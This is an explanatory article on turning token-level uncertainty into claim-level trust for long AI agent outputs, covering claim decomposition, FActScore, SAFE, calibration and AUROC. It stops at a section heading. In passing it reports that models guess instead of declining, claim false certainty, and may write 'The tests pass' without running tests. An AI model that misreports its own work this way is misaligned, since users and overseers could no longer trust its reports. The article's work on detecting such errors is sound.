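# From token-level uncertainty to claim-level trust in long outputs of AI agents

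## What are token uncertainty and claim-level trust?

A large language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Before it writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and those probabilities roughly indicate how certain the choice was. Token uncertainty is the general name for measurements of this kind. Claim-level trust is a judgment of how likely it is that a statement in a report is true, or that a database request was for the right record. People who rely on long texts need judgments about claims. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, the field that attaches degrees of doubt to a model's output, study how to derive those judgments from token uncertainty.

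Most of that research developed around single questions with short answers. Long outputs now often come from agents, systems in which a language model works through many steps and uses outside software. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected a core set of 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and found almost no work on agents from before 2024.

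Meanwhile, the tasks have become long. The research organisation METR measures them by the time a human expert needs. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means that an agent should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research and development, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure. Horizons given in exact hours are imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in METR's human timings could move its horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Still, someone who hands over a day of expert work will rarely want to redo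 it as a check, and at the 50% horizon half of the attempts fail by definition.

Models also tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with guesses, and readers can't tell a fluent guess from a fact by its wording. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, rather than declining to answer. It ranked second among all models for accuracy on that test, so a model with wide knowledge can still guess often.

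### How a model writes

The procedure, which Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, set out in more detail, is a loop. Software cuts the text so far into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors. At the end the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

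$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each probability therefore depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output.

Suppose the model has just written "Halden Pumps began trading in", where Halden Pumps is an invented company. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1998" coming next, 0.20 to "1997", and 0.10 each to "1999" and "2001".

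- **Token probability** is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. If it writes "1998", that is 0.60.
- **Token entropy** is how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Here it is 1.57 bits. With 0.97 on "1998" and 0.01 on each of the other years it would be only 0.24 bits.
- **Hidden state** is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers computes 32 such lists for "1998", one of which might begin (0.13, −1.02, 0.44, …).

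Token probability depends on which token the software draws, while entropy describes the whole probability distribution over possible tokens. If the random draw had produced "1997", the token probability would have been 0.20, but the entropy would still have been 1.57 bits. Papers often report the negative logarithm of the token probability, which is 0.74 bits for "1998" and 2.32 bits for "1997". Entropy is the average of that quantity over all the tokens the model might have drawn. The numbers in a hidden state have no obvious interpretation, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict something such as falsity.

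All of this requires access to the model's internals. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the leading models do not consistently provide token probabilities, and their owners do not publish hidden states either. Most experiments in this field therefore use open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download. It is usually unclear whether the results carry over to the strongest commercial models.

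### From tokens to runs

Suppose an agent is researching Halden Pumps. It calls a search tool, queries a database of company accounts, and writes a report of about 200 claims. This work contains units of very different sizes, and "wrong" means something different for each.

| Unit | Example from the company report | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "1998" | Only as part of something larger |
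| Span: a continuous stretch of tokens | "4,200 people", or the year in a database request | The name, figure or argument is the wrong one |
| Claim: a statement that is true or false by itself | "Halden Pumps employs 4,200 people" | The statement is false |
| Step: one unit of the agent's work | A piece of reasoning, a message, a search | The step is a mistake, given what the agent had in front of it |
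| Tool call: a structured request to outside software | A request for the revenue of Halden Pumps in 2024 | The tool or one of its arguments is wrong |
| Run: all steps and everything the tools returned | The whole job, from the assignment to the finished report | The job fails |

These units don't fit neatly inside one another. The sentence "Halden Pumps, which began trading in 1998, employs 4,200 people" contains two claims, and one may be true and the other false, so someone has to decide how to divide the text before scoring it. A tool call is a step, but a single wrong span inside it can make the whole call wrong. If the agent queries a database for 2023 when it needs 2024, the database returns an accurate figure for the wrong year, which ends up in the report.

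Oh and colleagues formalize an agent's run as a sequence of turns. At each turn $i$, the agent produces an action $A_i$, such as a message or a tool call, drawn from the model's probabilities given the history so far. The environment then returns an observation $O_i$, such as a search result or a reply from the user. Token probabilities measure how strongly the model favored its actions, but they don't measure whether the observations are reliable, such as whether a web page is accurate or a database is up to date.

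### Why token uncertainty is not doubt about truth

A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" with probability 0.50, "The capital is Paris" with 0.30, "It is Paris" with 0.15 and "Lyon" with 0.05. The first three answers mean the same thing, so that meaning has a probability of 0.95, even though the most probable wording has only 0.50. The entropy is 1.65 bits over the four strings but 0.29 bits over the two meanings. Lin and colleagues credit the idea of measuring uncertainty over meanings to Kuhn, Farquhar and their co-workers. This takes extra work because the model's output layer assigns probabilities to tokens, not meanings.

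The same thing often happens in long texts. After "Revenue", the model might assign a probability of one third each to "rose", "grew" and "increased". The entropy is then 1.58 bits, almost the same as for the founding year above, but the choice of word doesn't change the factual claim. Highlighting every high-entropy token in the company report would therefore mark many harmless word choices.

Even when the spread concerns the content, it can have different causes. Shorinwa and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real randomness in the matter (such as tomorrow's temperature), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. In their example of epistemic uncertainty, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2 as 6, but it is 5. More training data could correct that error, but it could not remove the randomness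 in tomorrow's temperature. A single entropy value combines both kinds of uncertainty with uncertainty about wording.

The opposite failure, a false claim with high token probabilities, is worse for a reader because it hides the error. A token's probability measures how well it continues the preceding text, given the model's training. If the search tool returns a page with the wrong founding year, 1989, the model may copy "1989" with probability 0.99. A falsehood that appears often enough in the training text can have the same effect. Probabilities can also be high because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the model invents a founder and writes "Erik" with probability 0.30. The surname "Lindqvist" may then follow with probability 0.95, and the rest of the sentence with even higher probabilities. Only the low probability of "Erik" would then indicate that the claim is uncertain.

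A model's stated confidence is a separate signal and can also be unreliable. In an example from Shorinwa and colleagues, a model gives a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, then generates the claim that it is "100% confident" when the user asks. That claim is itself generated text and need not match the probabilities of the tokens in the original answer.

### Calibration and ranking

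Whatever signal a method starts from, its scores should be calibrated and should rank claims well, and a method can do either without the other. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so 80% of all claims scored 0.8 should be true. Scores rank claims well if false claims score lower than true ones, whatever the exact values are.

Suppose a method gives each of the 200 claims in the company report a score, meant as the probability that the claim is true. A human checker then finds that 140 claims are true and 60 false, distributed like this:

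| Score | Claims | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 14 | 26 |

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts the items into groups, or bins, by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of true items in each bin, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share true}_b - \text{mean score}_b\bigr|$$

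In the example, the gaps are 0.06, 0 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If half the claims had a score of 0.6 and half a score of 0.8, and 70% of each half were true, separate bins would give an ECE of 0.10. One bin covering both scores would give 0, because the two errors cancel.

**The Brier score** is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better. A claim with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The average over the 200 claims is 0.182. It reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, since it is the sum of 0.006 for miscalibration, minus 0.034 for how far the groups differ in their share of true claims, plus 0.210 for the variability of a report in which 70% of claims are true.

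**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. There are 60 × 140 = 8,400 such pairs. The false claim has the lower score in 4,788 of them and the same score in 2,464, so the AUROC is (4,788 + 1,232) / 8,400 = 0.72. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

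**Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate** is the share of false claims caught when the reader sets a limit on how many true claims may be flagged. If the reader accepts false alarms on 10% of the true claims, the limit is 14 claims. Flagging everything with a score of 0.5 reaches that limit and catches 26 of the 60 false claims, a recall of 43%. In practice, this is often the most informative measure. The reader checks 40 claims and finds 26 errors, while 40 claims picked at random would contain about 12.

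Now replace the method with one that gives every claim a score of 0.7. Since 70% of the claims are true, the new score is perfectly calibrated, and it tells the reader nothing about which claims to check. Compare it with a third score that gives 0.30 to every true claim and 0.20 to every false one:

| | Score from the example | 0.7 for every claim | 0.30 if true, 0.20 if false |
|---|---|---|---|
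| ECE | 0.06 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.355 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall at 10% false alarms | 43% | 10%, by random choice | 100% |

ECE alone ranks the useless score first and the perfect detector last. The detector's scores are also easy to correct with some checked examples, by mapping 0.30 to 1 and 0.20 to 0, which preserves their order. No remapping can make the constant score separate true claims from false ones, because it gives every claim the same number.

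The problem also occurs in real agent runs. Oh and colleagues tested agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with a simulated user, where the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 succeeded in 96.5% of the telecom tasks. Assigning a confidence of 0.965 to every one of those runs would have been perfectly calibrated on that set, but it would not have helped anyone find the failures.

Calibration still matters when scores feed into decisions. A reader can estimate the number of errors in the company report by adding up one minus the score for each claim. The method in the example predicts 48 false claims, but there are 60. Someone deciding whether to send the report to a client needs an accurate total, which a good ranking of the claims does not guarantee. Calibrated scores for small units also don't guarantee a calibrated score for the larger unit they make up. Lin and colleagues give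 a counterexample in which every step of a run has a calibrated score but the run as a whole does not.

Papers do not always distinguish calibration from ranking in their wording. Oh and colleagues write that the uncertainty of a "calibrated agent" should predict its reward, but they require only that runs with a higher reward have lower uncertainty on average. This is a condition on ranking, and doubling every uncertainty value would not affect it. Even the ranking was poor on τ²-bench, where the average negative log probability of the agent's tokens predicted failed runs with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.65 across two models and two kinds of task.

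## How is a long output divided into claims that can be checked?

Suppose the report on Halden Pumps contains the sentence "It employs 4,200 people, bought the Danish firm Tolne Valves in 2011 and makes the most elegant pumps in Europe." A low score for the whole sentence would not show the reader which part was doubtful. Most methods therefore divide the text into small parts, a step called decomposition, and score each part separately. A language model usually does the dividing, and a typical procedure has five steps.

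1. List the atomic claims, which are short statements with one piece of information each. The purchase and its year become separate claims, since the purchase may be real and the year wrong.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the report. Researchers call this decontextualization. Here it turns "it" into "Halden Pumps".
3. Drop whatever nobody could verify, such as the elegance of the pumps.
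4. Match each claim to words in the original sentence. The model computed its probabilities for the tokens of that sentence, so the rewritten claim has none of its own.
5. Compare each claim with evidence and label it as supported or not supported.

| Claim after rewriting | Matching words in the sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Halden Pumps employs 4,200 people | employs, 4,200, people | Supported |
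| Halden Pumps bought Tolne Valves | bought, Tolne, Valves | Supported |
| Halden Pumps bought Tolne Valves in 2011 | bought, Tolne, Valves, 2011 | Not supported: the accounts give 2012 |
| Tolne Valves is a Danish firm | Danish, firm, Tolne, Valves | Supported |
| Halden Pumps makes the most elegant pumps in Europe | None | Dropped as an opinion |

Three of the four checkable claims are true, but the sentence as a whole is false. The order of the steps varies between systems. In everyday use, an uncertainty score replaces step 5 because checking evidence is slow and sometimes impossible. Researchers still need the labels to evaluate the scores, so mistakes in the labels distort the measured quality of every method.

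### FActScore and SAFE

The procedure owes most to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators corrected lists of atomic facts that a language model had drafted, and a second group compared each fact with English Wikipedia. For a response $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is the share of facts that the source supports:

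$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A system's FActScore is its average score over the responses in which it did not decline to answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Company reports often don't, since a wrong debt figure can matter more than ten wrong details about the founder. The score also does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but leaves out how she regained her place in the line of succession.

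Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model retrieves Wikipedia passages and judges each fact against them. In 2024 Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with web search in SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that SAFE used GPT-3.5 and took its evidence from Google results. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) says that SAFE splits text into claims using FActScore's prompt with some extra instructions, and uses a separate prompt to make each claim understandable on its own.

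Wei and colleagues also introduced F1@K, a measure that penalizes short answers. It combines precision, the share of facts that are supported, with recall. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by $K$, the number of facts a reader would want, and is capped at 1. A response with 30 supported facts out of 40 has a precision of 0.75. If $K$ is 100, its recall is 0.30 and its F1@K is 0.43.

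Swapping the source of evidence seems to change the totals only a little. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE with Wikipedia retrieval instead of Google, and the resulting counts of supported and unsupported facts correlated with the original SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. But two checkers can agree on totals and still flag different claims, and a reader correcting a report needs to know which claims are wrong.

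### Sentences, claims and spans

Sentences are the easiest unit to use because simple software can find them and each one corresponds directly to a run of tokens in the output. But they are too coarse for most factual text. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, graded the same biographies, written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, by claim and by sentence. They counted 72% of the claims as correct but only 46% of the sentences. Part of that gap arises because they removed subjective claims but kept every sentence. Errors were also easier to find among claims, where the best scores based on resampling reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for sentences.

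Atomic claims make errors easier to locate, but splitting a sentence into them can lose information. In an example from Bouchard and colleagues, a sentence lists all five of Katherine Ryan's professions, and one of the resulting claims is "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A method that turns claims into questions might then generate a question about her profession and count the answer "comedian" as a disagreement, although she is both. Splitting can also remove a causal link. "Revenue fell because the company lost its largest customer" becomes two claims, that revenue fell and that the company lost the customer, which can both be true even if the loss didn't cause the fall.

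Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson divide "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim for each state, then show that someone could go on to extract "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those cases.

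How a sentence is divided into claims affects the percentage of claims that are correct. If the extractor had not listed the purchase of Tolne Valves separately from its year, two of three claims would be supported instead of three of four, and the same sentence would score 67% instead of 75%. Percentages from different decomposition methods are therefore not comparable.

Entity spans, such as names, dates and amounts, are smaller still. They keep their original tokens, so they don't have to be matched back to the output, which makes them convenient labels for training probes on hidden states. But they leave out the relation between the entities. In one of Min and colleagues' biographies, PerplexityAI wrote that the grandfather of William Waldegrave was James II. Wikipedia does mention a grandson of James II, but he was an earlier Waldegrave, the diplomat James. Both names in the false claim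 belong to real people, and the error is in the relation between them. Entity spans also miss a wrong verb or a missing "not".

### How much context a claim needs

Checking a claim outside its paragraph can make a false statement look true. Gunjal and Durrett discuss a generated text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which credits her with a medal at the European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about another person of that name could then confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" solves this, but adding her birth date and club too would make the claim harder to verify, since a document could confirm the medal without mentioning those details. Gunjal and Durrett therefore argue for "molecular facts", which contain just enough context to be unambiguous.

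Gunjal and Durrett tested how excess context affects fact-checking, using 812 claims from ChatGPT responses in *Factcheck-Bench*. A model rewrote the claims to stand alone, for instance by expanding "The album was released in 2018" to say that "Blackpink in Your Area" is a compilation album. When a rewritten claim contained several facts, a model wrote an article that supported the rest of the response but left out one of the added facts. An automatic checker then accepted the short claim but rejected the rewritten one for 3.9% of all claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with a simpler prompt. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases by hand and judged that 43.8% and 72.5% of them, respectively, contained unnecessary context, or about 1.7% and 9.7% of all claims. The articles were synthetic and written to expose the problem, so the rates in ordinary use could be lower.

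Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people are bad at judging by eye whether a claim has enough context. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he expressed that support on a podcast about electric vehicles, a search may find that he opposes regulating AI, and the checker will call the claim false. Their test is to write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, gather evidence for each version separately, and count the missing context as a defect only if the verdicts differ.

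Claimify extracts claims in three stages. A language model first identifies any verifiable content in a sentence and removes the rest. It then looks for ambiguity and checks whether readers would agree on one interpretation, given the context. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle it, Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence, even if part of it is clear. Otherwise, the last stage writes the claims and puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

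Skipping ambiguous sentences avoids checking claims that are not in the report, but it leaves parts of the report unchecked. If a tool highlights only the doubtful claims, a skipped sentence will look the same as one that passed, so the tool would need a separate mark for text it has not scored.

### Does splitting improve the verdict?

Several groups have tested whether splitting a text into claims helps a checker judge it more accurately. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) divided texts with several published prompts, retrieved evidence for each part, scored the parts with a checking model, and combined the scores into one verdict. The figures below are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%. The WiCE dataset consists of claims from Wikipedia, and the FELM dataset consists of longer ChatGPT responses.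 The VeriScore prompt extracts only verifiable claims, while the FActScore prompt splits the text as finely as it can.

| Texts and checking model | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

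AlignScore, a weak checker on WiCE, gained two points from fine splitting, and MiniCheck, a much stronger one, lost nine. Hu and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on texts of complexity $k$, and let $k_o$ and $k_d$ be the complexity of the original text and of its parts. If $e_r$ is the error from one retrieval, $E_r$ the accumulated error from many retrievals, and $E_d$ the error from splitting, the accuracies without and with splitting are

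$$A(k_o)(1 - e_r) \quad \text{and} \quad A(k_d)(1 - E_d)(1 - E_r).$$

Suppose that one retrieval lowers a checker's score by 5%, and that splitting and repeated retrieval together lower it by 15%. If a weak checker improves from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.75 on parts before these losses, its score after them rises from 0.57 to 0.64. If a strong checker improves only from 0.88 to 0.92, its score after the losses falls from 0.84 to 0.78. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, but the formula reproduces the pattern in their results.

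The way the scores are combined also means that a single scoring mistake can change the verdict. Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the parts' scores and called a text supported if the result was above 0.5. If three parts score 0.95 and a fourth is mistakenly scored 0.10, the harmonic mean is 0.30, and the text is wrongly judged unsupported.

Longer texts should benefit more from splitting. To test this, Hu and colleagues put the preceding sentences in front of each WiCE claim. With MiniCheck, splitting then raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points instead of lowering it. This is weak evidence because they kept the old labels, although an added sentence might itself be unsupported, and because accuracy without splitting had already fallen to 55.5%. In a more convincing experiment, they asked a model to find and repair errors in the splits, such as vague references, repeated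 claims and altered meanings. On FELM with GPT-4o-mini, this raised the result with the FActScore prompt from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting. Much of the harm from splitting therefore came from bad splits and was avoidable.

Other work also gives little reason to split when only a single verdict is needed. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and multiplied the cost by two to four. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), a checker may do best at a different level of detail from the one FActScore's prompt produces, and a small trained model can choose the level to suit the checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed, verifiable limits on splitting instead of a learned rule. Too little splitting also causes errors. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition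 for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), one recurring failure was that a statement with several parts was left whole and accepted when the evidence supported only some of them.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that the evidence matters more than the split into smaller claims. They divided 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each one. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours. They scored its judgments with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours, where higher is better.

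| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.56 |
| Smaller claims, each with its own evidence and its correct label | 0.63 |
| The same, with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.60 |
| The same, without labels | 0.55 |
| Smaller claims with predicted labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

The clear gain in the second row needed both hand-picked evidence and correct answers for every part, which no working system has. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection of claims from many fields, splitting without labels and with all the evidence repeated lowered the score by 0.07. Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a cautious labeller, which often answers "unverified", does less harm than a bold one. Their results support this only weakly, since with separate evidence the cautious model led to a macro-F1 of 0.58 and the bolder Qwen3-14B to 0.60.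 The results do show that a labeller can be much worse on the parts, at 46% against 57% macro-F1, and still lead to nearly the same final verdicts.

All these experiments recombine the parts to evaluate the whole. But someone correcting the Halden Pumps report wants to know which claim is false, so the text has to be split anyway. The losses still indicate how much noise the splitting and the evidence search add to each label. The noise can be small when the prompt suits the material. Researchers examined by hand 120 segments from *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, and found problems in 11, mostly slight shifts in meaning or incomplete splits. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 over all 120.

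### Matching claims to tokens

Rewriting helps the checker but breaks the link between the claim and the token probabilities. For example, "Tolne Valves is a Danish firm" adds "is a" to the words of the original sentence and reorders the rest. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) restores the link with a second prompt. A language model receives the claim and the original sentence, and is asked to list the words of the sentence that help to derive the claim, in their original order. Software then looks up the tokens of those words and combines their scores into a score for the claim.

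In biographies written by Vicuna 13b, an open-weight model, about 5% of the claims could not be matched to words in the text, because the matching model gave no answer or listed words that did not appear there. Fadeeva and colleagues left these claims out of their tests. In a report of 200 claims, the same rate would leave about ten without a score. If claims that are hard to match are also more often wrong, leaving them out makes the scores look better than they are.

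Even a successful match can be misleading. In "It opened 12 plants in 12 countries", a claim about the number of plants depends on the tokens of the first "12", but a list of words doesn't distinguish them from those of the second. Pronouns are harder, because the rewritten claim names Halden Pumps while the matching token is "It". The model may have given "It" a high probability even if it had confused two companies a paragraph earlier. Claimify's brackets would help here, since they mark the words in the claim that have no tokens in the original sentence.

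Claims often share tokens. In Fadeeva and colleagues' display, a word that belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim stays unmarked. If the scores for the Tolne Valves purchase were right, only "2011" would be marked, because the other words also belong to the claim that the purchase happened. Without that separate claim, the whole phrase would be marked.

### Errors in the labels

Fadeeva and colleagues tested their scores on more than 12,000 English claims, treating automatic FActScore labels as the truth. They also had two people check 100 of the Vicuna claims against Wikipedia, and FActScore agreed with the human labels on 77.2% of them. A checker that approved every claim would have agreed on about 70%, the share that the humans found supported. With only 100 claims, the 77.2% figure is also uncertain by roughly eight points in either direction.

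Some of the disagreements are plain mistakes. FActScore accepted "Van Gogh was a pastor", although the Wikipedia passage says that he failed the entrance examination for theology. It also rejected the correct claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute. Other cases are debatable. The humans rejected "Sagan was a prolific writer", presumably because the passage calls him an astronomer and science communicator, yet Carl Sagan published many books. A claim marked "not supported" can still be true, because the label means that the evidence at hand did not confirm it.

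The effect on measured performance can be large. Take the report with 60 false and 140 true claims, and suppose that the labeller is wrong about 20% of each, at random. It labels 76 claims false, 48 of them correctly, and 124 claims true, of which 12 are really false. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of really false claims among those labelled false and those labelled true, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{real AUROC} - 0.5)(\pi_1 - \pi_0).$$

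Here $\pi_1 - \pi_0$ is 0.63 − 0.10, or about 0.53. A perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.77, and a detector with a real AUROC of 0.72 would appear to have 0.62. Random label errors shrink the differences between methods, but with enough claims they don't change the order. Non-random errors can be more harmful because they can make a detector look better than it is. This happens if the labelling model and the scored model have both learned the same popular falsehood, so that the label and the score agree.

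An automatic checker can estimate a system's overall score accurately even when it labels individual facts poorly. Min and colleagues estimated each system's FActScore to within two percentage points when they picked the best automatic version for that system. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a smaller model combined with a second test, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, so its overall scores were often too high. The smaller model and second test made more errors, but these largely cancelled out in the overall score.

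### Claims in an agent's report

FActScore checks every claim against one knowledge source. This is too simple for an agent's report, whose claims come from different places and need different evidence. Sorting the claims by origin before labelling them would be a useful extension.

| Origin of the claim | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled from training | "Halden Pumps began trading in 1998", with no search on the subject | An outside source |
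| Copied from a tool result | "Revenue in 2024 was €310 million" | The tool result, then the reliability of that result |
| Inferred from several results | "Revenue per employee was about €74,000" | Each input and the reasoning that connects them |
| About the agent's own actions | "The tests pass" | The log of the run |

The log makes it easier to sort claims by origin. If a figure appears in a tool result before it appears in the report, the agent probably copied it, although it might have known the figure already. If a claim has no counterpart in any tool result, the agent either recalled or inferred it.

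Copied claims need two labels, one for whether the agent copied the result correctly and one for whether the result was true. If a web page gives the wrong founding year, an agent can copy it correctly and still write a false claim. Agents also make copying errors. In a sample of 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, Min and colleagues found that a third contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence in a word, a number or a date. For example, one biography called a baseball player Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Citations did not help to find such errors, because PerplexityAI gave them for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. These figures are for a 2023 system, but they are a good reason to check what a cited page contains before trusting the citation.

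Searching for supporting text is the wrong test for inferred claims. If no document states Halden Pumps' revenue per employee, a checker like SAFE could reject a correct figure. It could also accept a wrong figure if the revenue is from 2024 and the number of employees is from 2022, because both inputs have support. The checker needs the inputs, their dates and the calculation together, so splitting must not separate them. A false input can also make the claims that depend on it irrelevant. Annotators in Min and colleagues' study labelled 14% of InstructGPT's facts irrelevant, mostly because they depended on an earlier unsupported fact.

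Claims about the agent's own work have no outside source. "The tests pass" is a common way to end a message about code, so a model may write it with high probability whether or not it ran any tests. To be understood on its own, the claim has to name the tests and the version of the code. It then divides into parts that can be checked against the log: the agent ran those tests, it ran them after its last change to the code, every test passed, and it had not deleted or skipped any beforehand.

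## How can token probabilities be combined into a score for one claim?

Matching a claim to its words in the report gives several token probabilities, but a reader needs one score. The simplest rules multiply the probabilities, average them, or use only the least certain token. All three mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A method called claim-conditioned probability is meant to keep only the doubt about the facts.

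### Three simple rules

Let $C$ be the set of tokens that belong to a claim, $p_j$ the probability of token $j$, and $H_j$ the token entropy at that position. Fadeeva and colleagues compared three rules, each of which gives a higher value to a more doubtful claim:

$$\text{Product: } 1 - \prod_{j \in C} p_j$$

$$\text{Perplexity: } \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \ln p_j\Bigr)$$

$$\text{Maximum entropy: } \max_{j \in C} H_j$$

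The product of the probabilities over an unbroken stretch of text is the chance that the model would write exactly those words. A claim's words usually have gaps between them, so this is only roughly true for claims. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. It is 1 if every token has a probability of 1, and 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5.

Take the false claim that Halden Pumps bought Tolne Valves in 2011, when the real year was 2012. Suppose that each word is one token and that the model computed these probabilities:

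| Word in the report | Probability | Alternatives | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| bought | 0.40 | exports 0.25, acquired 0.20, sold 0.15 | 1.90 bits |
| Tolne | 0.90 | Halvor 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
| Valves | 0.98 | Valve 0.02 | 0.14 bits |
| 2011 | 0.50 | 2012 0.40, 2010 0.10 | 1.36 bits |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.18, so the uncertainty is 0.82. The true claim that the purchase happened uses only the first three words.

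| Rule | Purchase in 2011 (false) | Purchase (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.90 bits | 1.90 bits |

Maximum entropy can't separate the two claims, because entropy is highest at the verb, which they share. The other two rules rank them correctly, but the true claim still looks doubtful.

The product of a claim's token probabilities tends to fall as the claim gets longer. Four tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.81, and twenty have a product of 0.36. A long claim can therefore look doubtful even if the model was fairly sure of every token.

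Averaging avoids this, but one doubtful word then has little effect on the score if the other words are predictable. If a claim has a year with a probability of 0.50 and nine other words at 0.99, its perplexity is only 1.08. A claim with ten words at 0.90 has a perplexity of 1.11, so it is rated more doubtful than the claim with the uncertain year. Using the highest entropy in the claim would catch the year. In preliminary experiments, Fadeeva and colleagues found that the highest entropy worked noticeably better than the average or the lowest.

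### Claim-conditioned probability

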